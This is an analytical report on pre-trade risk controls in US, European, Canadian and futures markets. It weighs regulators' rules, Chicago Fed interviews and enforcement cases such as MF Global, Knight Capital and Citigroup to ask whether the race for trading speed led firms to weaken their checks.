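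Opponents feared the rule would create a two-tier market. Large firms could afford their own exchange memberships and fast connections, while small ones depended on sponsored access for comparable speed. Small brokers also used it to get lower exchange fees. If the rule made sponsored access slower or more expensive, some small firms might leave the market, and the remaining brokers would face less competition.

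A related worry was that brokers that trade for themselves as well as for customers would gain an advantage if the required checks slowed customers' trades more than their own. For this reason, one commenter wanted brokers to be able to use customers' own risk software. Applying the rule to both kinds of trading reduces the problem, but it doesn't guarantee that the checks take the same time for both.

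The SEC accepted much of the argument that the rule would hurt small firms, including the loss of speed and the possibility that small brokers could merge. It replied that the rule barred brokers of every size from offering naked access, and that protection against a disorderly market justified the harm to competition. It also noted that only about 21 of the 1,375 brokers counted as small businesses (those with capital of $500,000 or less), and that very few small brokers seemed to offer naked access.

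That count doesn't fully answer the objection. Many of the firms that expected to suffer were customers of brokers, and the 21 don't include small trading firms that aren't brokers. The SEC's stronger argument is that the ban took the same option away from every firm. A small firm might still be slower than a large one, but it would no longer lose to a rival just because the rival had skipped its checks.

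Commenters disagreed about how the delay would affect the number of brokers. One expected an increase because trading firms would register as brokers to connect directly, while others expected small brokers to disappear. The SEC thought the two effects might cancel out and kept its estimate at 1,375.

### Europe, Canada and US futures markets

The European Union adopted more detailed requirements under MiFID II, its main law on securities markets, which has applied since January 2018. The law prohibits direct electronic access without pre-trade controls. A supplementary regulation, RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have controls including price bands and caps on the value and volume of an order and on the number of messages sent. It also requires a limit on how many times a strategy can repeat before the system shuts it off until a person restarts it.

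RTS 6 requires post-trade monitoring in addition to these checks. Firms must monitor their trading in real time, and their systems must generate alerts within five seconds of a problem. In the SEC's example, a firm would send $30 million of orders in those five seconds. Firms must also have a "kill" function that can cancel all their outstanding orders, and must assess and validate their systems every year.

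Like the US rule, RTS 6 lets firms set the level of most limits. But a companion regulation requires trading venues to run their own price and size checks. Europe therefore combines checks that firms can try to speed up with checks they can't avoid by changing brokers.

Canada stayed closer to the American model. National Instrument 23-103, which took effect in March 2013, requires automated pre-trade controls, including credit or capital limits, and puts them under the direct and exclusive control of the firm with access to the market. It also requires the firm to test an automated system before using it and at least once a year afterwards, and to be able to disable it immediately. Marketplaces must prevent trades beyond set price and volume thresholds.

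In 2012, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, issued rules for the brokers that guarantee customers' trades. These brokers had to set risk limits for each account and use automated checks to screen automatically executed orders. Exchanges that gave customers direct access had to provide controls to help these brokers manage the risk.

In 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, a much broader set of rules that would have required pre-trade controls at trading firms, brokers and exchanges. The trading industry objected strongly, especially to provisions letting the agency obtain the source code of trading algorithms without a subpoena. The CFTC revised the plan in 2016 and withdrew it in 2020.

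The CFTC adopted three "risk principles" in December 2020. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, must subject all electronic orders to pre-trade risk controls, and must report significant disruptions to the CFTC. The principles leave the design of the controls to each exchange.

This approach sets fewer detailed rules for trading firms, but it puts a check where they can't easily avoid it. If an exchange applies the same check to every order, a firm gains nothing by looking for a more lenient broker. Moving to another exchange is also difficult, because a US futures contract usually trades on only one. The approach has two weaknesses. The exchange earns fees from the firms it checks, and a principle gives the CFTC less to enforce than a detailed list of controls would.

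### The proposal of June 2026

The Market Access Rule is again among the rules the SEC wants to amend, according to its June 11 proposal, *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026). The proposal's main purpose is to repeal Rule 611, along with a restriction on quotes that match or overlap those on other exchanges. The SEC argues that faster connections and better market data have made Rule 611 unnecessary, and that the rule has raised costs and spread trading across too many exchanges.

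The proposal would remove Rule 15c3-5's partial exemption for brokers that forward stock orders to comply with Rule 611, because Rule 611 would no longer exist. The equivalent exemption for listed options would remain. The proposal would not change the credit limits, the error checks, the broker's exclusive control or the annual certification.

The edit could slightly increase the amount of checking. If exchanges continue to forward stock orders to the best price as a service to customers, the brokers that do this for them would need the full set of controls, even for orders that another broker had just checked. The SEC avoided this duplication in 2010 to save cost and delay. The SEC asked in its 2026 proposal whether the conforming changes are appropriate, so forwarding brokers had a chance to object.

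Comments on the possible repeal of Rule 611 closed on August 17, 2026. Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, reports that the SEC received about 1,200 comments and that its trading director, Jamie Selway, said in October that a decision was likely in the first quarter of 2027. Lyudvig (2026), in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, also points to early 2027. The exchange operator Cboe considers the possible repeal the most significant reform of US stock markets in decades. Gayed describes a dispute over whether investors would get worse prices and which exchanges would lose fees. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, wants to keep the rule, and five senators have warned that repeal would raise costs for small investors.

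## What trading firms, brokers and exchanges said in interviews and inspections

It is harder to find out which checks firms actually run than which ones the rules require. The Chicago Fed pointed out in 2010 that the public may never hear about errors at many high-speed trading firms, because these firms are privately held and have no customers. Its researchers then interviewed people across the industry and published the results in 2011 and 2012.

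The study drew on more than 30 interviews with nine proprietary trading firms (which trade with their own money), five brokers, five exchanges, four clearing organizations and a group of technology vendors, nearly all of them American. The interviewers started from published recommendations by regulators and industry groups and asked which of those controls each firm had. The papers don't name the firms. The sample wasn't random, and the researchers defined high-speed trading to include automated trading generally, so some of the firms may not have competed over microseconds.

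### Fewer checks on some strategies

Most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer pre-trade checks to some strategies than to others, and they told the Chicago Fed they did this to reduce latency. No other testimony in the study links speed to fewer checks so directly. The firms had little reason to invent an unflattering account of their own conduct. Their explanation is also plausible, because a firm that checks one strategy thoroughly already owns the software to check the others and is unlikely to leave checks out just to save on programming.

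"Most" here means most of a group of at most nine firms, since some of the nine may not have built their own systems. The Chicago Fed doesn't report which checks the firms left out or how much time they saved. A firm might have kept its size limit and dropped a slower calculation of its total position, which would be much less dangerous than trading with no checks. The broker or the exchange could also still check its orders. The interviews also don't show that firms removed checks over time, because they may never have written the missing ones for their fastest strategies.

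The Market Access Rule applies to brokers, so a trading firm that wasn't a broker could run only limited checks of its own as long as its broker ran the required ones.

Some firms also hurried to deploy new strategies, and a few said they could tweak old code and have one trading within minutes. One firm had two runaway algorithms. It added pre-trade checks after the first, and the second came from a bug that someone introduced while fixing the code behind the first. The added checks suggest that firms can also feel pressure to slow down for a while. A firm that has just had a runaway algorithm will probably think another is more likely than it did before, and accept more delay to prevent it.

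### Relying on the exchange

A firm can safely drop its own checks only if someone else's will catch the same errors. Staff at one exchange told Clark and Ranjan (*How Do Exchanges Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?*, 2011) that some proprietary firms with direct access had no pre-trade checks on their own platforms and relied solely on the exchange's. The Chicago Fed reported that some brokers did the same.

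The protection this gave varied by exchange. All five exchanges limited the size of orders and the rate of messages, though some sold firms extra message capacity. Four had price bands and the fifth had something similar, but a few didn't reject orders outside the band if they came from market makers, which are firms that continuously quote prices at which they will buy and sell. Only one exchange had credit limits, and only one supported limits on a firm's position during the day, and those were optional.

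Clark and McPartland (2012), in *How Do Clearing Organizations Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?*, also warn that some exchange limits may have been too wide to stop a bad order. When they asked staff at the four clearing organizations what kept them awake at night, one answer was that pre-trade controls "are needed, but they increase latency".

One exchange let market makers choose their own limits. Its staff told Clark and Ranjan that most set them at levels where the protection was "nil". Speed is a poor explanation for this. A computer takes about as long to compare an order with a limit of a million shares as with a limit of ten thousand, so loosening a check, unlike removing it, saves almost no time. Clark and Ranjan don't give the market makers' reasons, but a likelier one is that a tight limit could cut off a market maker's quotes on a busy day, when it most wants to trade.

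Staff at another exchange said credit risk was the clearinghouse's concern. Few exchanges looked closely at brokers' controls either. Two left audits to FINRA, and a third looked for irregularities only when a broker opened a new account. A fourth checked that brokers had exclusive control of the limits on customers' platforms, and rejected arrangements in which they did not.

One broker accused exchanges of promoting naked access to attract high-volume customers once the exchanges had become for-profit companies. Some high-speed firms owned stakes in exchanges. The Chicago Fed left open whether those owners would push for weaker controls, because they wanted speed, or for stricter ones, because they understood the danger.

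### What brokers required

For *How Do Broker-Dealers/Futures Commission Merchants Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (2012), Clark and Ranjan asked five brokers which pre-trade checks they required. Four let customers send orders directly to the market. The fifth didn't, and took part to express its concerns about the practice.

| Check | Brokers that required it |
|---|---|
| Order size limit | All five |
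| Position limit during the day | Three |
| Credit limit | Three |
| Limit on losses | "Some" |
| Limit on the largest long or short position | One |
| Message-rate limit | One, which didn't offer direct access |

The broker-dealers also ran checks that the law already required, such as checks for wash trades, in which the same party is both buyer and seller.

A message-rate limit could stop the SEC's hypothetical runaway algorithm, which a size limit would miss. But the only broker listed as requiring a message-rate limit was the one whose customers couldn't reach the market directly. The others may have relied on exchanges to limit messages. Clark and Ranjan suggested that regulators consider setting minimum standards for brokers' checks, and gave the message-rate limit as their example.

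### Competition for customers

One broker-dealer told Clark and Ranjan that, before the SEC announced the Market Access Rule, it had lost customers to brokers offering naked access or "light access" (fewer pre-trade checks). The SEC had warned about this competitive pressure. Clark and Ranjan don't report that the broker loosened its own checks in response.

One broker-dealer said that after the announcement it gained customers that had previously had naked access through a competitor. Every broker would now have to apply some checks, so some customers were choosing brokers for other reasons, such as connections to foreign exchanges and international clearing. This fits the argument that a common rule removes much of the reward for skipping a check. But it is one firm's account, and brokers have a motive to describe their rivals as lax. Two other broker-dealers said the rule had made no difference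 to their business.

Brokers also expected competition to continue under the rule. They warned that if regulators didn't specify the checks, trading firms would move to the brokers with the fewest. The SEC had deliberately left brokers to set their own limits.

A broker could also attract customers by running the same checks faster, and some advertised their speed. The Chicago Fed worried that others would speed up orders by making their checks less strict, but it didn't report any broker that had done so. Some brokers did set fewer limits for certain customers, which could make those customers' orders faster. They said this was because they had assessed the customers' risk.

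Other examples involved competition but not speed. Some futures markets match orders "pro rata", sharing out each trade in proportion to the size of the waiting orders, so a customer that places a bigger order gets a bigger share. One broker gave its customers larger size limits in these markets to improve their chances of getting trades. Being first matters less there, so the broker had little to gain in latency from loosening this check. Staff at a non-US exchange complained of a similar "race to the bottom" among European clearinghouses, which they believed were weakening their risk controls as they competed for business.

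The vendors' evidence is weaker than later accounts suggest. *What Tools Do Vendors Provide to Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (Clark, Ranjan and colleagues, 2011) quotes one vendor as saying that some clearing firms had let customers administer their own pre-trade limits "in the race to get more business". Another vendor believed that some limits, such as those on price and order size, were always in place. A month later, the paper on exchanges cited the vendor interviews for the stronger claim that some clearing firms may set no limits at all on customers with direct access. Customers who control their own limits may still set sensible ones, and handing over control doesn't make an order any faster if the same check still runs.

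### Runaway algorithms

Algorithms ran out of control more often than the researchers had expected. The Chicago Fed reported that this had happened at two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms (which would be six of the nine), at every exchange, and to customers of two of the four brokers that allowed direct access.

The exchanges gave more varied answers about how often they saw runaway algorithms. Staff at one told Clark and Ranjan that these were extremely infrequent and had never forced it to shut down a firm's server. Another had seen none since 2008, when an algorithm traded with itself 10,000 times. A third saw a few a year but could detect them only if they moved the price sharply, so it could miss one that slowly built up a position. The fourth said that runaway algorithms or clearly erroneous trades occurred daily in rarely traded options, and the fifth couldn't give a number.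 The exchanges had no common definition of a runaway algorithm, so these answers can't be combined into a rate.

The two brokers described five incidents in enough detail to look for a cause:

| Date | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | A firm switched off its risk system near the close, at the request of a prospective buyer. The system had been blocking a fault nobody knew about. | The firm bought $17–18 million of securities in 40 seconds and couldn't meet its margin requirements, so the broker took over its positions. |
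| 2009 | A trading venue stopped acknowledging orders for almost two minutes, and a customer's program kept sending more. | The venue received 999,000 orders, then deleted them at the customer's request. |
| Late 2010 | A customer started trading with altered old code that contained an error. | The customer lost a substantial sum in two minutes. Its risk system caught the problem only after it had traded 104 percent of its daily margin. |
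| Not given | A customer forgot to reset a message counter at the end of the day. | The customer traded 30 million shares, lost $500,000 and closed its stock trading desk. |
| Not given | A firm's trading platform lost contact with its risk platform and kept sending orders. | The firm bought $50 million of securities, reportedly lost $50 million and received a 30-day suspension. |

Clark and Ranjan don't attribute any of these incidents to a check that someone removed to reduce latency. In the 2008 case, the firm removed its checks for a test, with immediate consequences. In the last case, the trading platform failed open. A firm might design a platform that way to avoid interruptions or delays, or it might not have planned for the crash. The late 2010 case involved changes to old code, the same practice that let some trading firms launch a strategy within minutes.

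The sample is too small to rule out speed as a cause, and the brokers may not have known how their customers had designed their checks. Still, the incidents are a reason for caution about the trading firms' admission, because firms can cut back their checks for speed without that being the usual cause of failures. The Chicago Fed found no clear pattern in the causes.

The incidents also help estimate what a check is worth. One of the two brokers had seen three runaway algorithms in four years, so they may be more common than the public record suggests. Most of the incidents were far smaller than the £100 million failure in the earlier worked example. A check that stops several small losses may be worth more to a firm than one that guards only against a disaster, because the firm can usually pay for a small loss itself and so bears all of it.

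### Neglect where speed was not at stake

If speed alone had weakened the checks, post-trade monitoring should have stayed strong. The interviews show that much of it was poor too.

One broker had chosen a cheap risk system that needed someone to refresh its data by hand and took five to six minutes to calculate exposures, while the SEC's hypothetical algorithm could send $1.8 billion of orders in five minutes. Some brokers' systems didn't process trades made on a US holiday until the next day, although the markets were open for part of the holiday. Clark and Ranjan found that most of the brokers had no formal procedure for auditing customers with direct access, and only one of the five had a formal training program in risk management.

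Brokers also sometimes received the information they needed late. One of the five exchanges sent its trade reports only at the end of the day. Clark and colleagues found that some risk systems waited 10 to 15 minutes for data from several markets, including data on obscure products.

Cost explains some of these weaknesses, and the habit of relying on someone else probably explains others. Latency can't explain these weaknesses, and the Chicago Fed cited speed as only part of the reason firms didn't follow all the recommended practices. Weak monitoring also made limited pre-trade checks more dangerous, because a firm might take minutes to discover that it had let a bad order through.

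### The timing of the interviews

All the interviews with broker-dealers took place after the SEC announced the Market Access Rule but before it took effect in July 2011. The vendor's remark about clearing firms giving up control also predates July 2011. Much of the study therefore describes a market that was preparing for the ban on naked access. But the Chicago Fed didn't publish its summary until October 2012, two months after a software fault nearly bankrupted the trading firm Knight Capital. The series doesn't include follow-up interviews to show what changed.

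Some brokers gave Clark and Ranjan another reason for expecting the pressure to ease, which was that speed had become a commodity and many customers were paying less attention to it. Staff at two of the clearing organizations also thought that profits from high-speed trading had stopped growing. But the London data show that firms were still racing for stale prices in 2015, which suggests that speed still mattered.

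### What inspectors found later

Evidence from after the ban comes mostly from inspections. FINRA publishes an annual report on problems it has recently found in overseeing US broker-dealers. Global Relay's *FINRA releases 2025 Regulatory Oversight Report* lists the market access failings in the 2025 edition, which include missing pre-trade order limits, missing capital thresholds and too much reliance on outside vendors. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* covers the 2026 edition and lists unreasonable capital and credit thresholds, and firms that hadn't documented why their thresholds were reasonable.

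Some brokers still lacked basic controls more than a decade after the rule required them. FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) groups its findings by type of defect and doesn't give the share of firms with each one, so it's unclear how many brokers lacked controls or whether compliance is improving. Neither summary lists speed as a reason. Leaving out a limit could save time, but firms wouldn't trade any faster by failing to explain the limits they set. In its 2022 report, FINRA found missing limits especially in bond trading on alternative trading systems, where firms have much less to gain from a few microseconds than they do in stocks.

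FINRA published its 2027 report on December 7, 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes the report's main themes as AI, fraud and a group of complex products. Among other safeguards for AI agents, FINRA suggests keeping them out of trading systems altogether, in which case firms would not have to decide how fast a check on the agents' orders must be.

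In January 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, announced that it and national regulators would review pre-trade checks at investment firms that trade by algorithm. The review followed a flash crash in European stocks in May 2022. The regulators planned to examine how firms set their limits, whether a breach blocked the order or only produced a warning, and how firms oversaw any controls they had outsourced. Such questions can expose a weak limit but are less likely to reveal why the firm set it that way, because a limit loosened to win business can look the same as one set carelessly.

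The UK's Financial Conduct Authority reported in August 2025 on a sample of principal trading firms, like the nine in the Chicago Fed study. It found weaknesses in some firms' annual self-assessments, records of algorithm testing and surveillance for market abuse. Some compliance teams also lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the people who built the algorithms. None of this work delays an order, so doing it badly did not make the firms' trading faster.

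Inspectors can demand documents and compare them with the rules, which the Chicago Fed's interviewers couldn't do. But a firm has little reason to tell a regulator that it dropped a check to beat its rivals, and an inspector can record a missing check as a breach without asking why it is missing. The Chicago Fed didn't promise its interviewees protection from penalties, but it published their answers without names, which probably made them more candid about motives. An inspector could test these accounts by comparing the checks on a firm's fastest strategies with those on its slowest. If the fastest consistently had fewer checks, that would suggest speed was the reason, even if nobody at the firm admitted it.

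## What trading failures and penalties show about the cause

When a trading failure leads to a penalty, the regulator usually explains how the check failed, which inspection reports rarely do. In the best-known cases, the firm had left a check out, set it up wrongly, set it too loosely or made it easy to override. The chief executive gave speed as the reason in only one case, that of MF Global, the futures broker that lost $141 million on wheat in 2008. The regulator later described a configuration mistake instead.

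### MF Global's wheat loss

Evan Dooley was a broker in MF Global's Memphis office. His only customer hadn't traded for some time, and he mostly traded futures for himself through the firm's order system, OrderXpress. MF Global guaranteed those trades to the clearinghouse.

On the evening of February 26, 2008, Dooley began selling wheat futures from his home, betting that the price would fall. The CFTC's December 2009 settlement order, *In the Matter of MF Global Inc*, gives the fullest description of that night. His trading account was $3,004 in debit when he started. By 6 a.m. Chicago time, when the overnight session ended, he was short 16,174 contracts for May delivery, more than three times the federal limit of 5,000.

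At that moment his position showed a paper gain of $44.9 million, according to a ruling in MF Global's later dispute with its insurers, *New Hampshire Ins. Co. v MF Global, Inc* (Supreme Court, New York County, 2010). The market reopened at 9:30 and the price rose sharply, which turned the gain into a paper loss of $7.4 million by 10:00. Dooley kept selling until 10:11, when his position peaked at 17,181 contracts. Each contract covers 5,000 bushels, so every rise of a dollar a bushel would cost about $86 million.

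Dooley started buying contracts back at 10:14. Fifteen minutes later, the price had risen to the exchange's daily limit. A member of MF Global's risk staff noticed the position by 10:40, and the firm cut off his access at 11:18, after he had closed most of the position. MF Global paid the loss because Dooley couldn't.

Dooley pleaded guilty in 2012 to exceeding the federal position limits (New York Appellate Digest, 2022). He also admitted intending to trade beyond his means, knowing that MF Global would have to cover his losses. His incentives were an extreme version of those facing a thinly capitalized trading firm, because he could keep a $44.9 million gain but couldn't pay for a $141 million loss.

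### Two explanations for the missing limit

MF Global first blamed a "failure" in one of its order entry systems, Investment Executive reported. Its chief executive, Kevin Davis, soon said instead that existing controls could have stopped the trades, but the firm had turned them off in a few cases to speed up transactions by brokers who traded for themselves or took orders by phone. His account appeared in *MF Global rogue trader exposes Wall Street risk management deficiencies*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by the Royal Gazette. *MF Global sacrificed risk protection for speed, CEO says*, in the trade publication Risk, added that the controls slowed down a broker handling several phone orders at once.

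By April 2008 MF Global had changed its explanation again, saying it had learned since February that part of OrderXpress "was not configured properly". Investors quoted this statement in a lawsuit against the company; their complaint is available from the law firm Cohen Milstein (2010).

The CFTC reached much the same conclusion, finding that the limit on Dooley's position was "misconfigured", that MF Global hadn't adequately tested it, and that the firm believed appropriate limits were in place. It didn't mention speed as a reason. According to the decision in the insurance case, *New Hampshire Ins. Co. v MF Global Fin. USA Inc* (Supreme Court, New York County, 2020), the firm didn't dispute that its system administrator "failed effectively to turn on" the limit. That concession is fairly credible because it helped the insurers, who were arguing that the policy excluded losses from programming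 errors.

These accounts seem to contradict each other, since a firm can't deliberately switch off a limit and also believe that it is working. But they may refer to different checks. OrderXpress had two:

- A purchasing-power check rejected an order if the account didn't hold enough money to support it. MF Global used this check for customers.
- A position limit rejected an order that would take a user's total holding above a set number of contracts. MF Global used this check for its own brokers.

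Davis was talking about "buying power" controls, while the CFTC faulted the position limit. The most likely explanation is that MF Global exempted its brokers from the buying-power check, at least partly for speed, and relied on a position limit that it failed to switch on properly for Dooley. The firm responded by imposing buying-power controls on brokers, which fits this explanation. However, the CFTC didn't explain why brokers and customers had different checks, so this is an inference.

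If this explanation is right, speed and carelessness both contributed. The purchasing-power check would have rejected Dooley's first order because his account was in debit. A working position limit would have let him trade but capped the losses.

MF Global may also have had a reason for the exemption unrelated to speed. A former employee told the investors' lawyers that the firm covered brokers' margin, the collateral their trades required, as a form of "goodwill". In the insurance case, MF Global argued that Dooley didn't need the money in his account before he traded, as long as he paid within a reasonable time. A firm with that policy would have to switch off a purchasing-power check even if the check took no time. MF Global also earned commissions on its brokers' personal trades, so it had some reason to be lenient.

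### How strong the evidence for speed is

The speed explanation appears in many places, which makes it look better supported than it is. Three months after the CFTC's order, the Chicago Fed still said MF Global had removed the limits to increase trading speeds, citing a newspaper article from March 2008. In *Iowa Pub. Employee Ret. Sys. v. MF Global, Ltd* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit also repeated the explanation, but it was deciding whether the investors' lawsuit could proceed, so it had to assume their allegations were true. Most of these accounts seem to go back to what Davis said in the days after the loss.

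The main exception is another former employee, unnamed in the investors' complaint, who said that senior managers, including Davis, had authorized the removal of controls as early as 2005, because the firm's competitiveness depended on "seconds or fractions of seconds". The complaint also alleges that, to save time, MF Global disabled an on-screen box that asked brokers to confirm any trade above a certain value. These claims are more specific than Davis's account, but they come from lawyers who were trying to prove that the firm had misled investors about its controls.

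Davis's statement deserves some weight because he was admitting to a deliberate choice and calling it a mistake, which was embarrassing for a firm that had advertised its "robust" risk management. However, he spoke before the firm's consultants had examined the system, and customers might have found it more reassuring to hear that the controls were switched off than that they didn't work. Speed probably played some part in the exemption, but his statement can't establish that it was the main reason.

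Even if Davis was right, this wasn't a race over microseconds. Dismissing a confirmation box might take a broker one second, which is more than 20,000 times the median winning margin of 46 microseconds in the London race data. Campbell pointed out in *Bushel-whacked* that phone brokers were under less pressure to execute quickly than traders in electronic markets, and Davis described phone broking as a small and declining part of the business. Dooley had no phone orders to fill, so if the exemption was meant to help busy brokers, MF Global applied it too widely.

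The firm also neglected safeguards that couldn't have slowed an order. Between 6 and 11 that evening, one employee in New York monitored risk for all its US operations and missed Dooley's trades. The risk departments in Singapore and London missed them too. No one discovered the position until more than 16 hours after the session started. The exchange missed it because it checked traders' positions against the federal limits only at the end of each day.

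Dooley's supervisor had a personal reason not to intervene. He had secretly lent Dooley money to trade with, and Dooley was repaying him from the commissions the trading generated. In January 2008, Dooley made 1,594 round-trip trades overnight with about $400 in his account. The supervisor told him the volume was "out of line" and informed the branch manager, but neither reported it to the compliance department.

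These slower safeguards should have worked if speed had been the only problem, so their failure points to poor management across the firm. The CFTC (2009) announced a $10 million penalty, which also covered three unrelated matters, and required better training and monitoring.

MF Global's repairs suggest that it hadn't gained much from trading without the checks. Risk reported in *MF Global reveals new safeguards* that consultants restored and tested the trading controls, and that the firm hired more risk specialists, especially for nights. The firm now accepted whatever delay the controls caused. A loss of that size would make any firm more cautious, but a firm whose business depended on the seconds it saved would have found the change harder to make.

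### Knight Capital's old code

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US stocks. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Market Access Rule had been in force for a year and legally required Knight to have checks that could stop faulty orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains in detail why Knight's checks didn't stop them.

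The fault was in Knight's order router, the software that split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight was updating the router to support a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The new code reused a setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, without testing whether the function still worked.

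Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed because Knight didn't require a second person to check. When the new orders arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter.

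The faulty code processed only 212 customer orders but produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Other investors were affected too. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

Knight checked for erroneous orders before they reached the router, but had no adequate check on what the router sent out, such as comparing the number of shares leaving it with the number customers had ordered. One price limit applied to the router, but it didn't cover the orders involved because Knight had received them before the market opened. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it.

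The SEC didn't attribute any of these gaps to speed. It said only that speed makes errors worse, because a fast system can turn a manageable mistake into an extreme one. Nothing in its findings supports the idea that Knight's engineers kept checks out of the router to save time. They may have done so, since the router is the last step before the exchange and a check there would delay every order, but Knight's other failures are hard to explain that way.

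For example, having a second technician review the installation or retesting Power Peg in 2005 wouldn't have slowed any orders. Before the market opened on the morning of the failure, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. They tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which caused Power Peg to run on those as well.

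Post-trade monitoring was also weak. Knight's main tool displayed the firm's positions but not the limits on them, so whoever was watching had to remember the limits. It didn't send automatic alerts, and its reports fell behind when trading was heavy.

An automatic monitor running beside the router could have prevented most of Knight's loss without delaying orders. Knight lost an average of about $170,000 a second, so if the monitor had compared outgoing orders with incoming ones and shut down the router within five seconds, the loss might have been less than $1 million. This is a rough estimate, because the loss didn't build up evenly and depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares.

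Knight also had a strong incentive to avoid this failure, because it bore the $460 million loss itself. Its reviews of its controls suggest it hadn't considered the risk. When the Market Access Rule took effect, its compliance department mostly listed the existing checks and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

An earlier accident could have prompted that question. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes. The firm fixed that problem but didn't review its other systems. In March 2012, the chief executive signed the annual certificate that the rule requires, but didn't notice a drafting error in it. The certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied.

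Knight settled for a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

### Missing filters at Wedbush

The case against Wedbush Securities, a Los Angeles broker, is the closest of these to naked access. Wedbush was one of the five largest firms by trading volume on Nasdaq. In June 2014, the SEC (2014) charged it with failing to keep direct and exclusive control over the settings in its customers' trading platforms. The charges covered the period from July 2011, when the rule took effect, until at least January 2013.

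During that time, the SEC alleged, anonymous foreign traders sent orders for billions of shares a month directly to trading venues without the required filters (JD Supra, *Bridging the Week*, 2014). Just before the rule took effect, SEC staff had raised concerns with two Wedbush officials about one of the firm's largest customers. Wedbush is unlikely to have overlooked the problem the way Knight overlooked its old code.

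Wedbush admitted wrongdoing in November 2014 and agreed to pay $2.44 million and hire an independent consultant (SEC, 2014). In its announcement, the SEC didn't attribute the wrongdoing to a wish for lower latency.

Speed could have been part of the appeal for customers, but some were firms with thousands of overseas traders, for whom distance from the exchange would usually matter far more. The Chicago Fed estimates a delay of one millisecond per 100 miles, so a trader 3,000 miles away faces a delay of 30 milliseconds. Removing a 50-microsecond check would shorten that by less than 0.2 percent. This argument is weaker for any customers who ran their programs on servers close to the exchange.

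Letting customers control their own settings wouldn't by itself have made orders faster, but it makes a broker more attractive to customers who dislike having their orders stopped, and it saves the broker work. Competition for business explains Wedbush's conduct at least as well as competition for speed does.

### Loose limits and ignored warnings

Merrill Lynch had the required checks but set some of their limits far too high. In September 2016, the SEC announced that the firm would pay $12.5 million because its controls had failed to stop erroneous orders, which disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill's limit was 5 million shares per order, or about 63 days' worth of trading.

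Loosening a limit saves almost no time, and the SEC's announcement didn't mention speed. But a high limit avoids interrupting large, legitimate orders, and a single high limit for many stocks is easier to maintain than a separate one for each.

Citigroup's failure started the European flash crash that later led ESMA to review pre-trade checks. On May 2, 2022, a trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but created one worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell the shares throughout the day, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader canceled the order.

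The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million in May 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority found that the firm had no "hard block" to reject the whole basket, meaning a limit the trader couldn't override. The system displayed a pop-up warning, but the trader could dismiss it without scrolling down to read all the alerts. The firm's real-time monitoring was also too slow to escalate the problem.

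Neither regulator blamed the weak controls on a need for speed when announcing the fines. Speed would have been a strange reason, because the algorithm was going to sell the shares over a whole day and a block that took a few milliseconds would have made no difference. Citigroup may have wanted to spare its traders from reading long lists of warnings. That would resemble the case of the confirmation box at MF Global, where the concern was also a person's time.

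### The cases compared

In addition to the fault and the stated reason, the table covers whether a better check would have delayed orders. The answers, in the last column, are inferred from regulators' descriptions, which often show this even though regulators may not know why a firm left a check weak.

| Case | What was wrong with the checks | Did anyone give speed as the reason? | Would better checks have delayed orders? |
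|---|---|---|---|
| MF Global, 2008 | Purchasing-power check off for some brokers; position limit misconfigured and untested | The chief executive did; the CFTC didn't | Perhaps by seconds, for phone orders |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | No adequate check on the router's output; no automatic capital limit for the whole firm | No | Slightly if run on each order; not if run beside the router |
| Wedbush, 2011–2013 | Required filters missing; customers controlled settings | Not in the SEC's announcements | Yes for the filters; no for control of the settings |
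| Merrill Lynch, 2012–2014 | Limits too high to be useful | Not in the SEC's announcement | No |
| Citigroup, 2022 | No hard block on the whole basket; warnings easy to dismiss | Not in the regulators' announcements | Not enough to matter |

If competition over microseconds were the usual cause of serious failures, we would expect most of these firms to have lacked a check that would have slowed them down. Only Wedbush clearly fits this pattern, and its motive is unknown. Knight might fit in part. Merrill Lynch and Citigroup could have had much better protection with almost no loss of speed.

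Older incidents that the Chicago Fed collected look similar. In 2002, a trader at Bear Stearns entered an order to sell $4 billion of stock instead of $4 million, and more than $600 million changed hands before anyone noticed. In 2007, a Morgan Stanley trader used a tool that multiplied the size of an order by 1,000, and the bank traded $875 million of shares before canceling. A sensible size limit would probably have stopped both orders. Also that year, a Credit Suisse trader changed an algorithm's settings, which caused it to send 600,000 messages to the New York Stock Exchange in 20 minutes.

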